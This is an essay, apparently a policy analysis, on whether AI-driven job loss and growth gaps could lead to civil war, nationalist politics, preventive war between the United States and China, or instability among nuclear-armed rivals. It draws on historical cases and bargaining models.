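Most of this research is also about countries very different from the leading AI powers. Miguel and colleagues warn that their method would not work outside sub-Saharan Africa, because rainfall affects growth too little elsewhere. They also left wars between states for later research. The countries in Blair and colleagues' sample are on average 40% as wealthy as the world as a whole. Civil wars can spread across borders, so the findings might still matter indirectly if AI reduced incomes in poorer countries.

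### Growth without jobs

In a normal slump, governments are short of money, which makes war harder. If AI raised output and tax revenue while employment fell, governments would not face that shortage, but people without work would still have little to lose by fighting.

Whether revenue rose would depend on how the government taxed wages and profits. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of output, of which 60 go to wages and 40 to profits. The government takes 40% of wages and 15% of profits, which gives it 30 units. AI then raises output to 120, but wages fall to 45 and profits rise to 75. Revenue falls to about 29 units even though output has grown. If the government raised the tax on profits to 25%, it would collect almost 37 units.

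If the government still had 26 units of spending it couldn't easily cut, as in the earlier example, it would have almost 11 left for its armed forces instead of 4. If it also replaced half of the 15 units of lost wages, it would have only about 3. A government that supported the unemployed generously might therefore have no more to spend on war than before, at least until output grew further. That support would also give people a reason not to fight, as long as they would lose it by fighting.

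The closest precedent for this kind of economy may be an oil boom, which brings in a lot of money but creates few jobs. Blair and colleagues' results suggest that such a boom makes civil conflict more likely. But a rich AI power would probably have a much stronger government than most countries in their sample, and could use its revenue to pay off or deter potential rebels.

Wars between states would depend more on what governments could afford and how confident they felt. An AI boom would give governments more to spend and could make them more confident, although Blainey would expect unrest among the unemployed to make them less confident. The country as a whole would also have more wealth to lose in a war. The lack of new wars after 2008 is not very reassuring about an AI boom with high unemployment, because governments had less to spend after 2008 and could have much more in an AI boom.

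## Job loss, nationalist politics and hostile foreign policy

Mass job loss could also lead to war years later by changing who governs. Insecure voters may turn to nationalist parties, and if one wins power, its leaders may take risks abroad that earlier leaders would have avoided. This could happen even if the leaders aren't trying to distract voters from unemployment, and even if the jobs have come back by the time a war starts.

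Each step only makes the next one more likely, so the effect can weaken from one step to the next. Suppose a nationalist government has a 2% chance of starting a war in any year, compared with 1% for other governments, and mass job loss raises the chance of such a government from 20% to 35%. The yearly risk of war rises from 1.2% to 1.35%, an increase of one eighth. If a nationalist government were ten times as likely as others to start a war, the same political change would raise the risk by almost half. The danger depends heavily on how extreme the new government is, which is why people worry about a repeat of the 1930s.

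### The Depression and the far right

Germany is the usual example of a slump that brought extremists to power. *Political Extremism in the 1920s and 1930s* (de Bromhead, Eichengreen and O'Rourke, 2013) tested whether the same happened elsewhere, using 171 elections in 28 countries between 1919 and 1939. On average, parties that wanted to replace the political system itself won less than 4% of the vote in the last election before the Depression and almost 11% in their best election afterwards. Fascist parties gained the most. Communists did well in a few countries, but deeper slumps did not generally help them.

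Growth over three years or more affected the fascist vote, but a single bad year had no reliable effect. In countries where fascists already had some support, a fall of about 13 percentage points in three-year growth went with a rise of 1.75 points in the fascist vote. This suggests that displaced workers who soon find other jobs are much less politically dangerous than those who remain unemployed for years.

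The slump explains only part of the German far right's gains. Germany's economy grew by about 18% over the three years to 1928 and shrank by about 16% over the three years to 1932. According to the study's estimates, a change of that size would add 4.7 percentage points to the fascist vote, or 7.8 points in a country that had not been a democracy before 1914. The German far right gained 40 points on the study's main definition, and 19 on a broader one that also counts two older right-wing parties as fascist throughout.

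The rise in the fascist vote after 1929 also depended heavily on whether a country had lost the First World War and whether it had been a democracy before 1914. The vote rose by 2.5 percentage points in countries that had won the war or stayed out of it, but by more than 8 points in the defeated countries, even excluding Germany. In the pre-1914 democracies, it rose by less than 1.5 points. Most of today's leading AI powers differ from interwar Germany in both respects, but China lacks a long democratic tradition.

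Like Oneal and Tir in their work on disputes, de Bromhead and colleagues measured hardship by economic growth, not unemployment. It is therefore unclear whether either study's findings would hold if AI destroyed jobs while the economy grew.

### Why some countries turned to conquest

The United States had a deeper slump than Germany, with output falling by more than a quarter between 1929 and 1933. But voters responded by electing Franklin Roosevelt, and from 1935 Congress passed a series of laws meant to keep the country out of foreign wars. In Britain, more than a fifth of insured workers were unemployed at the worst point. Voters gave a huge majority to a coalition dominated by Conservatives, which spent most of the decade trying to avoid another war with Germany.

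Both countries had long-established parliaments, had won the First World War, and had voting systems that made it hard for small parties to win seats. Perhaps as important, neither had much to gain from changing borders. Britain already had an empire, while Germany had lost land that many Germans wanted back whatever the state of the economy.

Adolf Hitler had not won a majority, but he became chancellor in January 1933 because conservative politicians thought they could control him. He had argued for conquest in eastern Europe since the 1920s, and the Depression helped him gain the power to attempt it. By the time he invaded Poland in 1939, Germany had almost no unemployment. A study that compared each war with the state of the economy just before it would therefore count Germany as going to war in good times, and would miss the Depression's role.

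In Japan, hardship affected foreign policy through the army more than through elections. The prices of rice and silk collapsed, impoverishing the villages that many soldiers came from, and some young officers blamed politicians and big business. In September 1931, officers stationed in Manchuria, in north-eastern China, seized the region without the cabinet's approval. Naval officers murdered the prime minister the following May, and no party politician led another government until after the Second World War. Voters kept giving the established parties most of the seats in parliament. The economy was growing quickly again well before Japan began its full-scale war with China in 1937.

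Japanese army officers also had strategic reasons to want Manchuria, including its raw materials and its position next to the Soviet Union. Italy's Benito Mussolini, who invaded Ethiopia in 1935, had taken power seven years before the Depression began. So the Depression was neither necessary nor sufficient for an aggressive government. It seems to have been most dangerous where people already wanted to expand their country's territory and institutions were too weak to stop them.

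American isolationism and British caution may also have contributed to the war, by giving Germany and Japan less reason to fear resistance. Job loss today could similarly raise the risk of war by making a country's voters unwilling to defend its allies, even if its own government became no more aggressive.

### Elections after financial crises and import shocks

Funke, Schularick and Trebesch studied more than 800 elections in 20 democracies between 1870 and 2014. Their VoxEU summary, *The political aftermath of financial crises*, reports that far-right parties' share of the vote rose by about a third in the five years after a banking crisis, so a party with 10% of the vote would end up with about 13%. The full paper, *Going to extremes* (2016), found no similar pattern after ordinary recessions or severe non-financial economic shocks.

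An AI shock would not be a financial crisis unless the investment boom ended in a banking collapse, so this evidence is mildly reassuring. But how reassuring it is depends on why financial crises are different. If voters turn to the far right because they think bankers and politicians caused the damage and escaped the consequences, they could easily feel the same about AI companies.

Far-right voting was usually back to normal a decade after a financial crisis, according to Cohen-Setton's summary of the research. But a war could start within that decade, and a far-right party that won power could abolish elections and stay in office after losing its voters.

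Imports from China are a closer comparison with AI, because they destroyed particular jobs in particular places while the wider economy grew. American regions that faced more of this competition became more likely to elect right-wing Republicans, often in place of moderate Democrats, and exposed regions of Europe moved towards nationalist parties (Equitable Growth's *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets*).

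*Import Competition and U.S. Sentiment Toward China* (Arezki, Le and colleagues, 2024) found that local newspaper coverage of China became more negative in the places that competed most with Chinese goods, not only on trade but also on military and security matters. The study compared the positive and negative words in articles about China. To separate the effect of Chinese competition from other local problems, it used the growth of China's exports to other rich countries, which those problems could not have caused. Newspapers are an imperfect guide to what readers think, and the study matched each place with papers from up to 300 miles away. But *From Tiananmen to outsourcing* found a similar pattern in Congress, where members from the hardest-hit districts took positions hostile to China.

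This is some of the best evidence that job losses can affect foreign policy. In the bargaining model, such hostility would make concessions to China more politically damaging for American leaders, and so narrow the range of settlements they could accept. But being hostile to China is still far from wanting a war. Bisbee and Rosendorff (2021), in *Anti-Globalization Sentiment*, found that trade shocks made Americans with insecure jobs more isolationist as well as more nationalist, and isolationists might prefer not to defend China's neighbours.

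### Whom people blame when machines take jobs

Industrial robots had some of the same electoral effects as imports. Frey and colleagues (2018) found evidence that exposure to robots had swung the 2016 presidential election to Donald Trump. A small effect would have been enough, because he won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin by less than one percentage point each and would have lost without them. Im and colleagues (2019) linked the threat of automation to support for radical right parties in 11 West European countries.

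People who lose work to machines may respond by wanting to keep out foreign goods and workers. In a 2016 survey, Americans in occupations at higher risk of automation were more likely to oppose immigration and trade agreements. This held even in jobs that imports barely affect, such as teaching and restaurant serving, which suggests that people were not simply reacting to foreign competition. Wu (2023), in *Restrict foreigners, not robots*, tested the idea with an experiment and argues that people like technology too much to want to restrict it, so they try to protect domestic workers by restricting foreigners instead.

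Other experiments cast doubt on this. The political scientist Baobao Zhang told people about the jobs that automation might destroy, and in three studies their views on trade and immigration did not change (Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019)). If fear of machines readily turned into hostility towards foreigners, her warnings should have increased that hostility. They didn't reduce it either, so people who already blame foreigners may keep doing so even when they know that machines are the bigger threat.

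In *Why Different Economic Shocks Have Different Political Effects*, Baccini, Ciobanu and Pelc argue that offshoring causes more anger than automation because it benefits an identifiable group of outsiders. AI may differ from earlier automation because a few well-known companies gain from it. Most of those companies are American, so losing a job to AI could look much more like offshoring to an Indian programmer or a French translator than to an American worker. That might worsen relations with the United States, although few countries could consider going to war with it over lost jobs.

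Americans also pay much more attention to AI than they did a decade ago. In a 2016 survey that asked them about the country's most important problem, only three of 3,650 answers mentioned automation or technology. In 2026, 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next decade (Gallup 2026). In Axios' *Youth poll* (2026), more than a quarter of 18- to 34-year-olds thought that they or someone they knew had already lost a job to AI, though the true share is probably lower.

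So far, most of the anger seems to be aimed at companies and politicians at home. In a March survey by the polling firm Blue Rose Research (2026), 58% wanted the government to put helping displaced workers first even if that limited technology companies' profits, while 20% preferred to support innovation that eliminated jobs. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, argues that the answer was predictable because the question forced people to choose between workers and corporate profits. That is a fair criticism of the exact figures, but some voters also complained that big companies cared only about profit in Change Research's *Where Americans Stand on AI and the Workforce*, which let them answer in their own words.

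Competing with foreign rivals ranks fairly low among Americans' priorities for AI policy. In a September poll of 2,140 adults, about eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government's AI policy to protect American workers, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Only 31% approved of how Trump was handling AI, which he had opposed slowing down because he thought China would gain an advantage. These questions don't directly measure blame, but Americans would probably have cared more about competing with China if they had held it responsible for AI-related job losses.

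The campaigns for the November 2026 congressional elections also focused on domestic targets. Data centres became a prominent issue in major races. Residents of the Philadelphia suburbs put up signs opposing data centres, and officials in Washington considered having the government take stakes in AI companies (Garekar, 2026, *AI job losses, the scramble for answers in America*). Trump's party lost both houses of Congress, but voters were also unhappy about the war with Iran and the cost of living, so the result is weak evidence of how much AI mattered.

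This could change if unemployment rose sharply. Immigrants are an obvious target for blame. In EIG's *2025 American Worker Survey Topline* (2025), 40% of American workers already saw illegal immigrants as a threat to their careers, while 32% expected no effect. Neither party has won much trust on AI. In the September poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more, 21% the Republicans, and 39% neither (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026)). That leaves room for a new leader, who would find it easier to blame foreigners than to explain how to bring back office jobs that AI can do for less.

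The anger could also be directed at the country's own government. In *Could Artificial General Intelligence Adoption Start a Civil War in America?* (Small Wars Journal, 2025), the defence researcher Timothy Heath considers what might happen if AI displaced lawyers, analysts and other educated professionals. They have money, connections and organizing skills, and Heath fears they could lead already discontented workers against the government. He expects a breakdown of the state or a civil war rather than an attack on another country.

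### From a nationalist government to a war

Voters may choose a hawkish leader when the world is becoming more dangerous, so comparing the foreign policies of different governments is misleading. *Is There a War Party?* (Bertoli, Dafoe and Trager, 2019) avoided this problem by comparing countries after very close presidential elections. Chance largely decides who wins such elections, so countries where the right narrowly won should otherwise resemble those where it narrowly lost. Electing the right-wing candidate made countries more aggressive, and electing a candidate from a party out of power made them much more likely to start militarized disputes, particularly in the new leader's first year.

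The second result matters for AI-driven job loss even if nationalists don't benefit. Voters who lose their jobs often vote out the government, whichever party is in office, so mass displacement could bring many inexperienced leaders to power at about the same time. But the finding comes from close elections and may not apply to landslides.

*Right-Wing Populist Leaders, Nationalist Rhetoric, and Dispute Initiation in International Politics* (Joo, Bolte and colleagues, 2025) covers populist leaders from 1886 to 2014 and finds that right-wing populists were more likely to start disputes, but only in democracies where citizens were active in politics. In its survey experiments in India and Japan, nationalist rhetoric increased support for a more forceful foreign policy. Bolte explains that civil society groups then press an elected leader to act on the rhetoric, whereas a dictator can make threats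 and later drop them.

This mechanism can't explain the worst case of the 1930s, since Hitler had abolished democratic politics long before he went to war. Destradi and Plagemann (2024), in *Do Populists Escalate International Disputes?*, call the wider evidence inconclusive. They expect populists to become more hostile mainly in disputes that they have used to mobilize supporters and in which the leader personally makes the decisions. A populist who campaigned against AI companies might have no such dispute with another country, but one who blamed China for unemployment would find it harder to back down in a crisis over Taiwan.

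Tariffs are a more likely response to job loss than military threats, and they seldom lead directly to war. The United States and China have been in a trade conflict, on and off, since 2018 without going to war. In the 1930s, tariffs and trade blocs helped nationalists in Germany and Japan argue that their countries needed territory of their own to secure markets and raw materials. But Hitler's plans for expansion were older than the Depression, and Japan seized Manchuria before Britain adopted a general tariff in 1932.

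Cutting off something a country can't replace is more dangerous than taxing its exports. The United States stopped selling oil to Japan in the summer of 1941. Japanese leaders had no other adequate supply and chose to attack before their reserves ran out. The embargo was a response to Japan's expansion, not an attempt to protect American jobs. Tariffs meant to protect workers from AI would more plausibly raise the risk of war slowly, by reducing the trade that both sides would lose if they fought.

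## Growth gaps between states and preventive war

A growth gap could lead to war even if both countries had full employment and secure leaders, because it can create a commitment problem. Political scientists call a war "preventive" when a country starts it now to avoid facing a stronger rival later. Levy summarizes the reasoning as "better now than later" and adds that the issue in dispute matters less than which side will be stronger.

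### When fighting now is worth it

Suppose two states dispute something that brings benefits year after year, such as control of a sea route. Today's benefits are worth 1, and all later benefits together are worth W. The declining state would win a war today with probability p, but its chance will soon fall to p − d. The winner keeps everything from then on, and war costs the declining state c. Fighting today is therefore worth

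p(1 + W) − c.

If the two stay at peace, the most that the rising state can offer today is all of today's benefits, worth 1. Its promises about later benefits aren't binding, so the two sides will divide those according to the new balance of power, which leaves the declining state a share of p − d. Peace is therefore worth at most

1 + (p − d)W.

The declining state prefers war if the first amount is larger, which simplifies to

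W·d > 1 − p + c.

The left side is what the state would lose later by waiting. The right side is what it would lose by fighting today: the certainty of getting all of today's benefits, and the cost of the war. With p = 0.6, c = 0.3 and W = 5, the right side is 0.7, so the state would fight if its chance of winning was about to fall by more than 14 percentage points. A fall from 60% to 45% would be enough, even if its rival conceded everything it could today.

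The loss would have to be larger if the war were more destructive. If c were 2, it would have to exceed 48 points. If c were above 2.6, no loss would be large enough, because the state can't lose more than the 60% chance it starts with. Nuclear weapons can raise the cost far above that level.

The condition treats each state as a single person who knows the odds, and it assumes power shifts only once. It also assumes that the later split matches each side's chance of winning, so the two sides share whatever they save by avoiding a later war.

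In Fearon's fuller version, the rising state makes the demands and keeps all of those savings. Its chance of winning rises from p1 to p2, and benefits in the next period count for only δ times as much as benefits now. The declining state attacks if

δp2 − p1 > c(1 − δ)².

With the same numbers as before (W = 5 corresponds to δ = 5/6), a loss of more than 9 points is enough, because the declining state expects worse terms in peacetime.

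*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) instead gives the savings from avoiding war to the declining state, and assumes that war destroys a share s of all present and future benefits. If both sides care about the future almost as much as the present, the declining state attacks when its chance of winning is about to fall by more than s/(1 − s). This threshold is 11 percentage points if war destroys 10% of the benefits, and 43 percentage points if it destroys 30%.

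### Speed, secrecy and ways out

Powell's general result is that war breaks out if power shifts between one decision and the next by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains after each side gets as much as it could secure by fighting. When power shifts slowly, the rising state can keep the peace with a series of concessions. A decline that takes thirty years should therefore be less dangerous than the same decline over three. An AI boom might be riskier than earlier periods of uneven growth because it could shift power faster.

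However, Krainin (2017), in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, shows that a slow but persistent shift in power can also cause war, sometimes after a delay. Frendem, Joseph and Spaniel (2025), in *Explaining peace during long and rapid power shifts*, reach a similar result for a rising state that has to pay for arms to gain power. But where earlier models predicted war, they find that a "grand bargain" is also possible, in which the declining state makes one large concession, the rising state stops arming, and the threat of war deters it from starting again.

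The risk also depends on how certain the shift is. *Preventive War and Sovereign Debt* (2022) finds that unlikely but extreme shifts are the most dangerous. AI-driven growth of 30% a year would be such a shift. The study also finds that war is more likely when governments pay more interest on their debt. One reason may be that a rising state with cheap credit can borrow against its future gains to pay off its rival. In the first example, an extra payment of 0.5 today would raise the loss needed for war from 14 points to 24.

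Debs and Monteiro (2014) object in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investment, not from economic growth that happens by itself. If a rival can see the investment, the threat of preventive war deters the state from making it. If the investment is secret, the state may hope to finish before anyone notices, and its rival may attack on suspicion alone. The American invasion of Iraq in 2003, over weapons that did not exist, fits this description. AI could be a difficult case because its economic effects would be visible, but a government might hide what it was doing with the technology.

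A rising state can also reduce the danger by giving up some of its new strength. Fearon sees this as the reason for the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too. If power came from AI, a government might share access to the technology for the same reason, though its rival would have to trust that the access would continue.

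### Which state starts the war

In these models the declining state attacks and the rising state wants to wait. In *The War Ledger* (1980), A.F.K. Organski and Jacek Kugler argued instead that the rising state attacks. Their power-transition theory holds that the strongest country runs the international order to suit itself. A challenger that dislikes the order can't change it while much weaker than the leader, so the danger is greatest when the challenger has nearly caught up or has just overtaken the leader. The theory leaves open why a challenger that is still growing would attack, since it should do better by waiting.

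*An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) explains why a rising country might still go to war. A dominant country can restrict a weaker one's access to raw materials and markets, and it can't credibly promise not to. The weaker country expects to lose part of the return on any investment, so it invests too little and stays poorer than it could be. If the two countries together lose more from this underinvestment than they would from a war, the weaker one may fight even though it is rising. The risk is lower if international institutions restrain the dominant country, or if the weaker one has a large sphere of influence to trade with. American limits on selling advanced chips to China are such a restriction, but China has a huge home market and its own chip industry.

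Dale Copeland argued in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) that major wars usually begin when a state with great military strength expects a deep and lasting decline. Economic weakness can contribute to that expectation even while the state still has the best army in the region.

A more recent theory concerns countries whose long boom is fading. Beckley (2023), in *The Peril of Peaking Powers*, argues that these have been the most dangerous countries of the past 150 years. Rapid growth gave them the means to challenge others, and the slowdown gave them a motive to seize markets and resources. The theory can apply even while their economies are still growing as fast as a rival's, or faster.

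These theories disagree about what AI would do to relations between the United States and China.

| Theory | If AI widens the American lead | If AI helps China overtake |
|---|---|---|
| Power transition | Less danger, because China is further from parity | More danger, mainly from China |
| Preventive war by a declining state | More danger from China, while it is still strong enough to fight | More danger from the United States |
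| Peaking powers | More danger from China if its own growth slows | Less danger from China |

An American AI boom would therefore be reassuring under power-transition theory but worrying under Copeland's. The historical cases might help in choosing between the two theories.

### Germany in 1914

Germany's economy overtook Britain's shortly before 1914, and by then Germany made more than twice as much steel. Supporters of power-transition theory see the First World War as a German challenge to Britain, the leading power. But in the July 1914 crisis, German leaders were more worried about Russia. Russia had begun a programme to enlarge its peacetime army by more than a third by 1917, and was using French loans to build railways towards the German border. That spring the chief of the German general staff told the foreign secretary that Russia would finish rearming in two or three years, and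 that Germany should fight while it could still win.

This is close to the situation in the model. Fearon points out that a stronger Russia could have pressed its claims in the Balkans even if it was not planning an attack, and Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally, might not have survived. Russia could have promised restraint, but nobody would have believed it would keep the promise after 1917.

Fearon still doubts that fear of Russia's growth caused the war by itself, because German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. He thinks this fear made them much more willing to risk war. A growth gap today would probably also make leaders less careful in a crisis that began over something else.

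Germany's economy was still growing steadily, so the case fits Beckley's theory less well. The forecasts that lead to preventive war can also be badly wrong. The Russian threat turned out to be smaller than it looked, since the Russian army suffered huge defeats and the state collapsed in 1917.

### Japan in 1941

The American economy was about five times as large as Japan's in 1941, so Japan was far from overtaking it. Monteiro and Debs quote Organski's 1968 observation that the weaker side had started the major wars of the twentieth century "almost without exception".

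Japan had grown quickly for decades, but by 1941 its position relative to the United States was about to get much worse. In July 1940 Congress had voted to expand the American navy by about 70%. Japanese planners estimated that their fleet was about 70% as strong as the American one in late 1941 and would be only around 30% as strong by 1944. The oil embargo made waiting even less attractive, and going to war in 1941 with a small chance of success seemed better than going to war two years later with none.

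Both the preventive-war model and Monteiro and Debs's theory can explain Japan's decision to go to war in 1941. Japan was losing strength, and the dominant economic power had embargoed supplies it needed. Beckley's theory fits Japan's earlier expansion better, because growth had been slow in the 1920s, before the army seized Manchuria. By 1941, Japan's main problem was the embargo rather than a slowing economy.

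A declining state also needs a plan for winning. Dong Sun Lee studied fourteen power shifts among great powers from the past two centuries, including these two. He concludes that war is more likely if the declining state has a strategy of manoeuvre, which promises a quick victory, than if it expects to wear the enemy down. Germany planned to defeat France within weeks and then turn on Russia, and Japan planned to cripple the American fleet at the start. Neither plan worked as intended. In the model, a plan like this raises p and lowers the expected cost of war, so even a modest expected decline can be enough to lead to war.

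### Shifts that ended peacefully

The American economy overtook Britain's in the 1870s and was more than twice as large by 1913, yet Britain never went to war to stop American growth. In 1896 the British government gave in to American pressure to accept arbitration over Venezuela's border with a British colony. In 1901 it gave up its right to share control of any canal across Central America, and it later withdrew most of its warships from the region.

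War with the United States would have done Britain great harm, because it could hardly have defended Canada and would have been exposed to rivals closer to home. Britain also had less to lose by waiting, because a strong United States threatened British influence in the Americas but not Britain itself. Both facts make the condition for preventive war harder to meet. But the two countries also shared a language, had elected governments and traded heavily with each other, so we can't tell from this case which of these factors kept the peace.

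Foreign Policy's *China Is a Declining Power* uses the United States as an example of a peaking power, because it suppressed strikes, built a large navy and expanded overseas after its post-Civil War boom ended. In 1898 it fought Spain, which was much weaker. Even if slowing growth makes countries aggressive, they may choose targets that can't do them much harm.

China's rise is the largest recent shift in relative economic size. Its economy was about 6% of the size of the American one in 1990 and about 70% in 2020, measured at market exchange rates. The United States didn't attack to prevent this, and for much of the period it encouraged trade and investment that helped China grow. Nuclear weapons probably made a preventive war unthinkable, but many American leaders also had reason to be patient because they expected China to become friendlier as it became richer. China's rise shows that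 a large growth gap sustained for thirty years need not lead to war, but it is weaker evidence about a gap that opens in three years.

### Counting the cases

Researchers can easily find support for any of these theories by choosing which countries to compare. In 1914 Germany was rising relative to Britain and declining relative to Russia, so both Organski's followers and Copeland's can cite the war as evidence for their theory. Europe had six great powers at the time, which makes fifteen pairs, and in a set that large one country will nearly always be gaining on another.

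Theorists also have to decide what counts as a power shift and what counts as a failure of peace. In *Destined for War* (2017), Graham Allison listed sixteen cases over 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a leading one, and found that twelve ended in war. Adding a few overlooked peaceful shifts would lower that share considerably. An article in Foreign Affairs counts nearly a dozen great powers over the past 150 years whose rapid growth gave way to a long slowdown, and states that none of them "accepted the new normal quietly". But a state could fail that test by repressing people at home or expanding its navy, without going to war. Japan did not attempt conquest after its boom ended around 1990, though it depended on American protection.

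The risk of preventive war also depends on whether leaders believe their country has peaked. Hass (2024) argues that Chinese leaders explicitly reject this idea about China. They think they have more room to gain influence as American dominance fades, so they have no reason to act before it is too late. An American AI boom could change their minds if they concluded that China could not match it.

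Statistical studies avoid picking famous cases, but they need a measure of what leaders expected, because preventive war responds to future rather than present power. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015) built such a measure by forecasting each state's later chance of winning a war. When one state in a pair could expect its chance to rise, the other was more likely to start a war against it. This supports the theory that the declining side attacks.

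The forecast explains less than 1% of the variation in conflict, and other studies have found that fast growth and military spending also explain little. But almost nothing explains much of the variation in an event this rare. Suppose that power shifts quickly between a pair of states in a tenth of years, and that war breaks out in 0.3% of those years and 0.1% of the others. A quick shift would triple the risk of war but explain only about 0.03% of the variation. The studies are therefore compatible with shifts in power substantially raising the risk of war, though they show that most shifts pass without one.

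Richard Ned Lebow goes further and rejects the whole approach. In his own data on wars since 1648, he finds no support for power-transition theory. He finds that rising and leading powers rarely fought mainly for security or wealth, and fought much more often for standing, meaning their rank and the respect of others. His result depends on judging each government's main motive, which is difficult when leaders had several. A growth gap could also lead to war through standing, because a proud country that AI had left behind might resent its loss of rank even if nobody threatened it.

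### From economic size to military power

All of this assumes that faster economic growth makes a country stronger in war, but growth often does so only slowly, or not at all. In 1820 China produced roughly a third of the world's output and Britain about 5%, by common estimates, but Britain easily defeated China in the war of 1839–42. Most of China's people were farmers who produced little more than they needed to live on, so the government had little to spend on a modern navy. Tufts Now (2026) cites Britain's victory over a longer-established power as an example of what industrialization could do.

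Some rich countries don't want large forces. In the 1890s the United States had the world's largest economy and an army of fewer than 30,000 soldiers. When it later decided to arm, its military spending rose from less than 2% of output in 1940 to more than a third by 1944. Beckley thinks the country would now find this harder. He told Tufts Now that it has "a major weakness" in turning its potential strength into actual forces.

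A simple calculation shows how long the delay could be. Suppose two countries have equal economies and equal forces, and 5% of their weapons wear out each year. One country's economy then doubles overnight, but its forces grow only as fast as it can buy new weapons, so after five years they are still far from doubled. The table assumes that the other country's forces stay the same and that each side's chance of winning equals its share of their combined strength.

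| Measure of strength | Ratio after five years | Slower country's chance of winning | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic size | 2.0 | 33% | 17 |
| Forces, if military spending stays at the same share of output | 1.23 | 45% | 5 |
| Forces, if the share also doubles | 1.68 | 37% | 13 |

With p = 0.5 and the earlier values of c and W, the slower country would fight over a loss of more than 16 points. It would go to war if it judged by economic size, but not if it judged by the forces its rival could have in five years. The loss would keep growing after those five years, so the delay might only postpone the decision to fight. AI could also shorten the delay, for example by speeding up weapons design or improving the software in existing weapons.

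AI may be slow to raise economic growth. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding argues that countries gain a lasting advantage by spreading a general-purpose technology through their whole economy, rather than by inventing it or dominating the industry that makes it. Spreading it takes decades and requires many ordinary engineers as well as a few brilliant ones. Germany led the world in chemicals before 1914, but the United States overtook Britain largely by using machine tools and standardized parts across many industries. In the 1980s Japan seemed to be winning in electronics, but American companies used computers more widely.

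If AI follows this pattern, the country with the best models may not pull ahead economically, and its rivals will have years to adjust. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts a more direct link between AI capability and economic strength. If AI agents can replace skilled workers, a country's economic strength may depend on how capable its AI is and how many chips are available to run it. A rival could then judge the coming shift in power from chip deliveries and new data centres, well before it appeared in growth figures or army size.

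An AI-driven growth gap could create a dangerous period in which one country is clearly going to be much stronger but isn't yet. German leaders acted in 1914 on a forecast that Russia would be much stronger by 1917. But they could point to soldiers and railways, while a government today would have to justify a war over a rival's office software and factories. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that the United States or China would go to war over activity that looks harmless, though they think either might take great risks to stop the other from gaining a decisive advantage.

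## How an AI lead could affect nuclear-armed rivals

The United States and China could each retaliate with nuclear weapons even after suffering a nuclear attack, an ability that strategists call second-strike capability. A preventive war between them could therefore bring nuclear retaliation, and a nuclear war might well cost ten times today's prize. In the earlier example, if war cost more than 2.6 times that prize, no loss of power could satisfy the condition for war (W·d > 1 − p + c).

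An AI lead could undermine this result if it threatened the rival's nuclear weapons. A state that could destroy them all in a surprise attack would no longer have to fear retaliation, and could demand almost anything. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* describes the danger that the rival might see this coming and attack before the technology was ready. But both sides could still retaliate at that point, so the rival would still lose 10 from the war. Its leaders would need to believe that far more than usual was at stake. If they valued later benefits at 20 instead of 5, because losing would mean permanent foreign domination, a loss of more than 52 percentage points would be enough to justify attacking.

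A limited attack could also be worthwhile, because it might not lead to nuclear war. Suppose sabotaging a rival's data centres would save a state from losing 10 percentage points. Avoiding that loss is worth 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. If the only downside is the risk of nuclear war, the state gains from sabotage as long as the chance that it starts a nuclear war is below 5%. Governments that would never choose a nuclear war might take such risks repeatedly, and ten attacks with a 2% risk each carry a combined risk of about 18%.

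A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows how much a nuclear first strike depends on the odds of success. The strike pays only if the prize is worth more than

(I + (1 − π)D) / π,

where π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before the enemy can launch them, D is the damage from retaliation and I is the cost of attacking. If D is 10 and I is 0.3, the prize must be worth more than 1.4 when the chance of success is 90%, 10.6 when it is 50%, and 93 when it is 10%.

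The paper contrasts this with a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. It assumes that the winner will dominate other countries so completely that they can't retaliate. If so, waiting would not make a country any safer.

### Whether AI could disarm a nuclear power

Fearon disputes that assumption. In a collection of papers from the research organization RAND, he argues that AGI will not free any country from the threat of losing its cities to a nuclear-armed enemy (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025, in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*).

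North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Before such weapons existed, it would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless another great power was its ally. Fearon concludes that even massive growth from AGI would not help a country conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

He compares war between great powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A country that is losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid, so how much each side cares about the dispute matters at least as much as the strength of its army.

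AGI could change this only by enabling a nearly perfect defence against a rival's weapons or a first strike that destroys all of them. In a first strike, the attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at about the same time. If there were 200 such targets and the attacker had an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, it would destroy all 200 only 13% of the time. Even with a 99.9% chance, at least one weapon would survive 18% of the time.

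Nobody could test the whole operation beforehand either. Fearon doubts that even AGI could reliably estimate the chance of success when thousands of uncertain steps have to work together on the first attempt. By contrast, people who run an air traffic system can learn from its everyday failures.

The other country could also make the task harder by building decoys or moving missile submarines into large lakes that hostile submarine hunters can't reach. It could hide weapons on the seabed or smuggle them into the attacker's own cities. Russia has already reacted this way to American missile defence, by developing a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo. Several of these countermeasures would themselves be dangerous, because a hidden bomb is harder to guard and easier to lose control of.

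Fearon argues that a cyberattack could disable a nuclear rival's communications only for a while, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. Countries can also separate their nuclear systems more strictly from outside networks. He has no answer to an AGI that could manipulate the officers who control the weapons, but points out that a country facing such an AGI would have even bigger problems.

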